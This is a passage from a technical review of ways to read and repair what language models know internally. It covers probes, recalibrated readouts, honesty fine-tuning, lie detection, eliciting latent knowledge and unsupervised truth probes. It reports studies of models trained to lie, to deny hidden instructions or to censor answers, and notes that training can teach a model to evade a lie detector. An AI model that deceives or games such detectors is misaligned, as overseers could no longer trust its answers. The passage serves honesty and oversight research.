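The added decodability faded when Dingeto continued training with the heads removed. The probes' AUC fell to about 0.84 within 250 steps and to about 0.80 after 2,000, close to that of a model that never had the heads. Applying the head loss on every tenth step preserved much of the gain.

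RECAP makes a model easier to check, but it doesn't correct wrong answers. When Dingeto replaced the hidden state that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour hardly changed. Getting the model to use that content would require training it on the answers themselves or adding a separate readout that returns them.

### Fine-tuning and internal methods on honesty

The most direct comparison of the two approaches used models that give false answers even though they seem to have the right information. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested five such cases with Anthropic's Claude models. In one, Claude chose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user appeared to have harmful intentions. In another, the researchers had trained a model to follow encrypted instructions and deny receiving any.

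Fine-tuning the models on unrelated examples of honesty raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%. In these examples, an assistant admitted to deceptive instructions or to an earlier lie. Adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised the rate further, to 65%. Training on ordinary code, instructions or web text had clearly less effect. Steering with an honesty vector helped, but less than fine-tuning.

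Internal methods also did poorly at detecting lies. Asking the unmodified model whether a quoted response contained falsehoods gave an AUC of 0.82, and using the fine-tuned model with an honesty prompt gave 0.88. Asking a steered model gave 0.54, barely better than chance. In a separate test on Claude Haiku 3.5, a probe trained on simple honest and dishonest pairs reached 0.70 on role-played lies, compared with the 0.96 that earlier researchers had reported for Llama 3.3 70B. Reading only the last token raised the best result to 0.82.

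This test is harder for probes than most of those above because Wang and colleagues allowed no labelled examples from the five cases. They also built the steering vector from a single pair of responses and warn that more development might improve the methods that failed. In the harmful-intent case, one internal feature in Claude Haiku 3.5, for "correct multiple-choice answer", detected every lie. A readout aimed at the right information can evidently work very well, but training was an easier way to improve general honesty.

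*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on models that Chinese developers had trained to censor political topics, rather than models that researchers had trained to lie for the test. Across ten answers per question, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the relevant facts before honesty fine-tuning and 73% after it, more than with steering or any other method. The fine-tuning data didn't mention the censored topics, so the facts must already have been in the model. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, perhaps because it partly undid the censorship training.

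A model trained to state something false may come to believe it, in which case there is no lie to detect. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that this makes many earlier results hard to interpret, whether detection succeeded or failed. They surveyed seven families of trained models and in most found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in each of their cases but remain unsure about two.

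Retraining against a lie detector can teach a model to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that such training reduced deception when the detector caught a high share of lies, the training responses did not come from the current model, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

### A decision procedure

An engineer can work backwards from the model's answer and should stop once the remaining error is too small to justify a larger change. For each diagnosis, the table lists the least invasive repair with some evidence to support it.

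| Diagnosis | Repair to try first | Supporting evidence | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer scores hold the evidence, but the threshold is wrong | Fit a threshold, or an offset for each answer | Qwen3-0.6B rose from 50% to 81% on the logic test | Accuracy stays well below that of a probe |
| The state at the answer position holds the evidence, but the scores don't | Return a probe's answer, or fit new output rows | On emotional speech, Phi-4-MM's own answers were right 27.9% of the time and a probe's 72.2% | Accuracy falls on new speakers, templates or formats |
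| The evidence appears at other positions or layers, but not at the answer position | Prompt the model to write the intermediate information down, or read it where it is decodable | Listing the items first raised two models to at least 98% on counting | The written list is right but the answer is still wrong, or the new readout only matches a text classifier |
| No probe finds the evidence anywhere | Allow written reasoning, then retrain | Qwen 2.5 7B solved 91.6% of grade-school math problems with working; a probe on the state before any working got 50.3% on a multiple-choice version | The final answers are no better than immediate ones |

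If a threshold fails, the engineer should compare the AUC of the margin with that of a probe. If the two are similar, a new readout would add little, and the missing evidence has to come from further computation or training. If the probe's AUC is clearly higher, the next step is to use the probe's answer.

If a new readout works on familiar questions but not on new groups, adding more varied training examples is the easiest thing to try. If that doesn't help, or if the model has to write freely, LoRA with the original output head is a reasonable next step. If a task needs a new head, the engineer should fit it on frozen features before training anything else.

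The routing diagnosis has the weakest evidence. A probe can fail at the answer position because the information has changed form there, and the success of LoRA on attention in Garcia's counting test didn't prove that routing was at fault. If a prompt and an alternative readout both fail, it makes sense to train only the layers after the point where the information can still be decoded. The fine-tuning result in *Sophon* partly supports this.

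Written reasoning is worth trying before retraining because it adds computation without changing any weights. Each new token passes through every layer and can draw on the prompt and all earlier tokens, so the model can compute information that its first hidden state did not contain. Written reasoning can also recover more than a fitted threshold does, as it did for Qwen3-0.6B on the logic test.

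Training happens once, but reasoning adds computation to every question. Suppose prompts have 200 tokens and reasoning adds 1,000, which takes about five times as much computation as reading the prompt. Ten training passes over 5,000 examples take about as much computation as reading 150,000 prompts. If training works equally well, it uses less computation overall after about 30,000 questions.

Reasoning does little to help when training has taught a model to give false answers. Casademunt and colleagues found that turning on reasoning made little difference to honesty in the censored models. Wang and colleagues found that showing the reasoning to a lie detector raised its AUC by only about 0.02 on average.

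If none of this works, as might happen on the long maze paths where neither the margin nor a probe did much better than chance, the engineer has to train the model on the task itself. The run has failed if accuracy rises on familiar templates but stays flat or falls on new ones, in which case a wider range of examples or a better starting head may help. It has also failed if the model gets worse at unrelated tasks. The engineer can then mix ordinary text into the training data, penalize changes to the weights more strongly, or keep the new weights in a LoRA adapter that the software switches on only for the repaired task.

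## Testing whether the repaired decision holds and whose belief it reports

A repair can raise accuracy on new test questions and still fail when someone changes the prompt, the task or the model. Higher accuracy also doesn't show whether the new readout tracks the truth, the model's own belief, or the opinion of the people who labelled the training examples, because these usually coincide on questions that people can check.

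### A new format with the same right answers

In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) measured how much a trained model depends on the format of its input. They trained Qwen3.5-2B to complete small tasks on simulated web pages. At each step, the model received a list of named fields, including the task, the state of the page and the available actions, and chose an action by its code. They then changed only the presentation of the input. They could compute the best policy exactly, so they could confirm that the change did not affect it.

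| Presentation | States where the model's top action changed | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 85.0% |
| Fields in reverse order | 52.0% | 19.2% |
| Action menu as a list | 9.2% | 86.0% |
| Action codes shifted | 27.7% | 57.1% |
| Action codes reversed | 30.0% | 68.2% |
| Action codes permuted | 25.3% | 67.6% |

Reversing the fields removed no information, but the model then failed most tasks. Reversing the action codes changed slightly more choices than shifting them but did less harm, because some decisions matter more than others.

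Mu and colleagues split the error in a model's action scores after such a change into three parts:

error after the change = target shift + training residual + readout drift

The target shift is the change in the ideal scores from the old format to the new one. The training residual is the model's error in the old format, and the readout drift is the change in the model's own scores between formats. For example, if the ideal margin of one action over another is 2 in both formats, but the model's margin is 1.8 in the old format and −0.5 in the new one, the model picks the wrong action in the new format. Its error there is −2.5, made up of a target shift of 0, a training residual of −0.2 and a readout drift of −2.3.

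Here "readout" means the preferences a model expresses through a given format, so the drift can arise anywhere in the network. The study tested a fully trained model rather than a probe or a new threshold. But engineers also tend to fit probes and thresholds in one format, and the offsets in the logic test varied with the prompt.

A model can perform worse when it is first moved to a new format and still do better there after further training. Mu and colleagues moved trained models between six setups, which differed in features such as batched clicks and automatic checks. In nine cases the move hurt performance at first but left room for improvement, and the researchers trained those models further in the new setup. In seven of the nine, the new setup had raised the best achievable return (reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model's choices), and all seven models ended up better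 than they had been in the old setup. The other two gained nothing. An engineer comparing formats should therefore refit the repair in each one before choosing.

### Tests to run after a repair

| Change in use | What to try | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts and formats | Reword the question, reorder its parts, rename the options | Different answers to the same question |
| Free generation | Let the model pick any token and write at length | Missing or malformed answers |
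| New tasks | Ask questions that need a different skill | No gain over the unrepaired model |
| Later model versions | Apply the old readout to the updated model, then refit it | A clear gain from refitting |
| Unrelated requests | Compare the original and repaired models on ordinary prompts | Changed or worse outputs |

The format test works without labels. If each question has only one right answer and two formats lead to different answers on 20% of the questions, at least one answer to each of those questions is wrong, so the error rate averaged over the two formats is at least 10%. Agreement is much weaker evidence about accuracy, since a model that always answers YES gives the same answer in both formats.

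Engineers who rely on a probe need to test it as well as the model. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that prompts asking for reasoning left answer accuracy intact but could substantially change how well a probe separated right answers from wrong ones. The effect depended on the model and the features the probe used.

A test that allows only the listed answers can hide a failure in free generation, as it did with Garcia's retrained digit rows. Single-token probes fail on long reasoning. Boppana and colleagues attribute this to the model's prediction changing at particular tokens, so that no fixed position reliably encodes the final answer. The engineer should therefore test a probe at every position where the software will use it.

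New tasks need their own test because probes can transfer poorly, as KAPPA's did.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) offers a useful design for testing later versions of a model. The researchers fitted a truth probe once on the unmodified model, then applied it unchanged to each altered version, under a plain prompt and three system prompts. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, show why this check matters. They studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly harmful. In Llama 3.3 70B, truth probes fitted before and after such training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. The old probe still detected the change they were studying, but they refitted it for their main comparison. Training a model against a probe can also stop the probe from tracking what it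 originally tracked.

Detecting rare side effects takes a large sample. If 1% of unrelated answers changed, an engineer who checked 300 of them would see no change about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The main gain can also be less certain than it looks. If a repair corrects 60 of 1,000 answers and makes 40 others wrong, the gain is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point (√(60 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.01).

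### Truth and belief

A probe trained on true labels learns to use whatever in the hidden state predicts those labels, which may not be the model's belief. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. An answer y to a question about Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the most probable value of Y according to the agent's model of the world, given what the agent observes.

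Suppose a language model assigns a 70% probability to Sydney being Australia's capital and 30% to Canberra. Its honest answer would be Sydney, even though the correct answer is Canberra. A probe trained on questions that invite misconceptions might choose Canberra because it has learned that the popular answer is usually wrong. This would make the repaired system more accurate without revealing what the model believed. KAPPA's "knowledge probe" was also trained on correct answers, which isn't enough to show that it reports what the model knows.

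This difference matters to an overseer who wants to know whether a model gave an answer it represented as false, but not to an engineer who only wants right answers. It also matters for questions that nobody can answer reliably, because there are no true labels to train on.

### The reporter problem

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrated this with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show. In some sequences, a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict the video correctly, but a person who sees only the video would think the diamond was safe.

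The obvious repair is to add a second head, the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People label simple cases where they are sure what happened, then train the reporter on those labels. At least two very different reporters fit the labels perfectly. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's representation of the world into an answer. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

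| Event | Diamond still there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A theft in plain view | No | No | No |
| A theft behind a faked video | No | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only the first two kinds of event, both reporters have the same loss. Mistakes in the labels give the simulator a lower loss. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 cases, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect translator matches only 990.

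A penalty on unwanted reporters might help, but it is hard to find one that the simulator can't avoid. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a simulator uses that state as a random seed to choose among the explanations a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without describing what the state represents.

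Friedl and colleagues proved more general results about agents that act optimally under any change in their environment. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every such agent will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

The second result covers only training methods that don't favour one agent over another equally capable one, so it may not apply to a method that uses hidden states to favour honest agents. It also doesn't establish how likely a simulator is. The proof assumes that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, which Christiano and colleagues consider one of the hardest parts of the problem.

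### A search without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels by relying on logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). It saves the model's hidden state for each statement, then subtracts the average "Yes" state from the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from the "No" states, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

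A linear probe followed by a sigmoid gives each statement a probability p of being true. Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving both statements a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 produce a loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 produce 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 in the first case.

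The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that was more accurate on the test set, so their evaluation used labels, though they describe a way to avoid this in principle.

Across five models and ten datasets, the models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time on average. Moving the threshold to balance the two answers raised this to 67.2%, CCS reached 71.2%, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this lowered the accuracy of the balanced answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this is evidence from one model that CCS can track the right answer when the output doesn't.

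### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the CCS loss is not specific to knowledge. If h is any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains the letter q, a probe can output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The probe therefore has zero loss whether or not h has anything to do with truth.

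This proves that such probes exist, but leaves open whether a linear probe can express them and whether training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods at judging the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

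In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of Alice, a character described as an expert. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected whether Alice's word matched the label at the end of the prompt.

A third test avoided this ambiguity by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The examples in the prompt showed her sorting texts by topic. She sorted them correctly unless they were about a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. The other two unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

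Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist because representing the beliefs of many people and groups is useful for a language model, and each set of beliefs can be logically consistent. Subtracting the two averages removes only the most prominent difference within the pairs, so *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a different normalization. Removing a distracting feature can help, but it doesn't identify which remaining feature is knowledge. A probe trained on labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but such labels record what people know rather than what the model knows.

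### Models that err on purpose

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models for testing whether a probe still recovers the correct answer when the model's output is wrong. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

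The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt. On these, the truth and the model's output agree, so a probe could learn either one. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt, and computed

share of gap recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is an AUC of 0.87, from a probe trained on true labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's answers. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

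| Probe | All models | Mistral 7B, one prompt template | Mistral 7B, mixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, on pairs of answers | 75% | 87% | 83% |
| Labelled, difference in means | 69% | 74% | 74% |
| CCS, fitted on Alice's easy questions | 54% | 67% | −1% |
| CCS, fitted on all questions | 15% | 23% | −5% |

CCS did much worse when it used every question, even though it needs no labels and so should benefit from using them all. With varied prompts, it failed completely on Mistral 7B, while the labelled probes still performed well.

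Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. A refitted output head uses the last hidden state, so it may be especially likely to reproduce Bob's errors. Accuracy on Alice's questions can't show whether it does. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose AUC margin over chance was at least 95% of the best layer's margin.

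They also tested a detector that flagged unusual combinations of probe outputs across layers. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. It did worse on datasets where Alice's and Bob's answers barely differed, which suggests it detected more than the name.

This is strong evidence that a model can represent the right answer in a context where it has learned to give a wrong one. But the setup favours probes. The errors follow simple rules, and in most experiments the researchers added them with LoRA, which changes a model less than full fine-tuning does. On average, full fine-tuning reduced the share recovered from 56% to 53%. The experiments don't test a reporter whose human teachers make subtle mistakes that neither they nor the researchers can find.

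### Later attempts

Researchers can also teach a model a secret, so they know what a correct report of its knowledge would be. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a word without saying it. Both prompting and internal methods, including the logit lens, recovered the word, so access to hidden states was not essential in this case.

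Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a truth probe tracks a character's beliefs instead of the model's. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and used the probe to score false statements that each figure would have believed. Typical false statements score 0 on their scale and typical true ones score 1. Fine-tuning the model to play the figures raised the scores of the figures' false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended these beliefs in just 14.2% of cases when challenged. More intensive character training raised the scores by 0.124 and the defence rate to 62.3%.

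The small shift suggests that ordinary role-play changes what a model writes more than what it represents as true. However, these statements scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, well above the score of a typical false statement. The probe may partly track how plausible a claim sounds or how often people have made it. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that truth probes may measure coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

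Two proposals train the model itself to report more accurately. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second personality with access to the model's internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model during training how good the oversight is, then asks it at deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Both still depend on the model generalizing from cases that people can check.

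An engineer can narrow down what a readout tracks only by using cases where the possible explanations predict different answers. Questions the model gets wrong show whether the readout tracks the truth or the model's output, and questions that most people get wrong, but that careful checking can settle, show whether it tracks human opinion instead. Adding a character's false opinion or a random word to the prompt shows whether the readout follows the addition. For questions beyond human ability, the closest available test is to train the readout only on labels for easy questions and use the withheld labels for hard ones to check it, as Mallen and colleagues did. Even a readout that passes may fail on questions harder than any the engineer could check.
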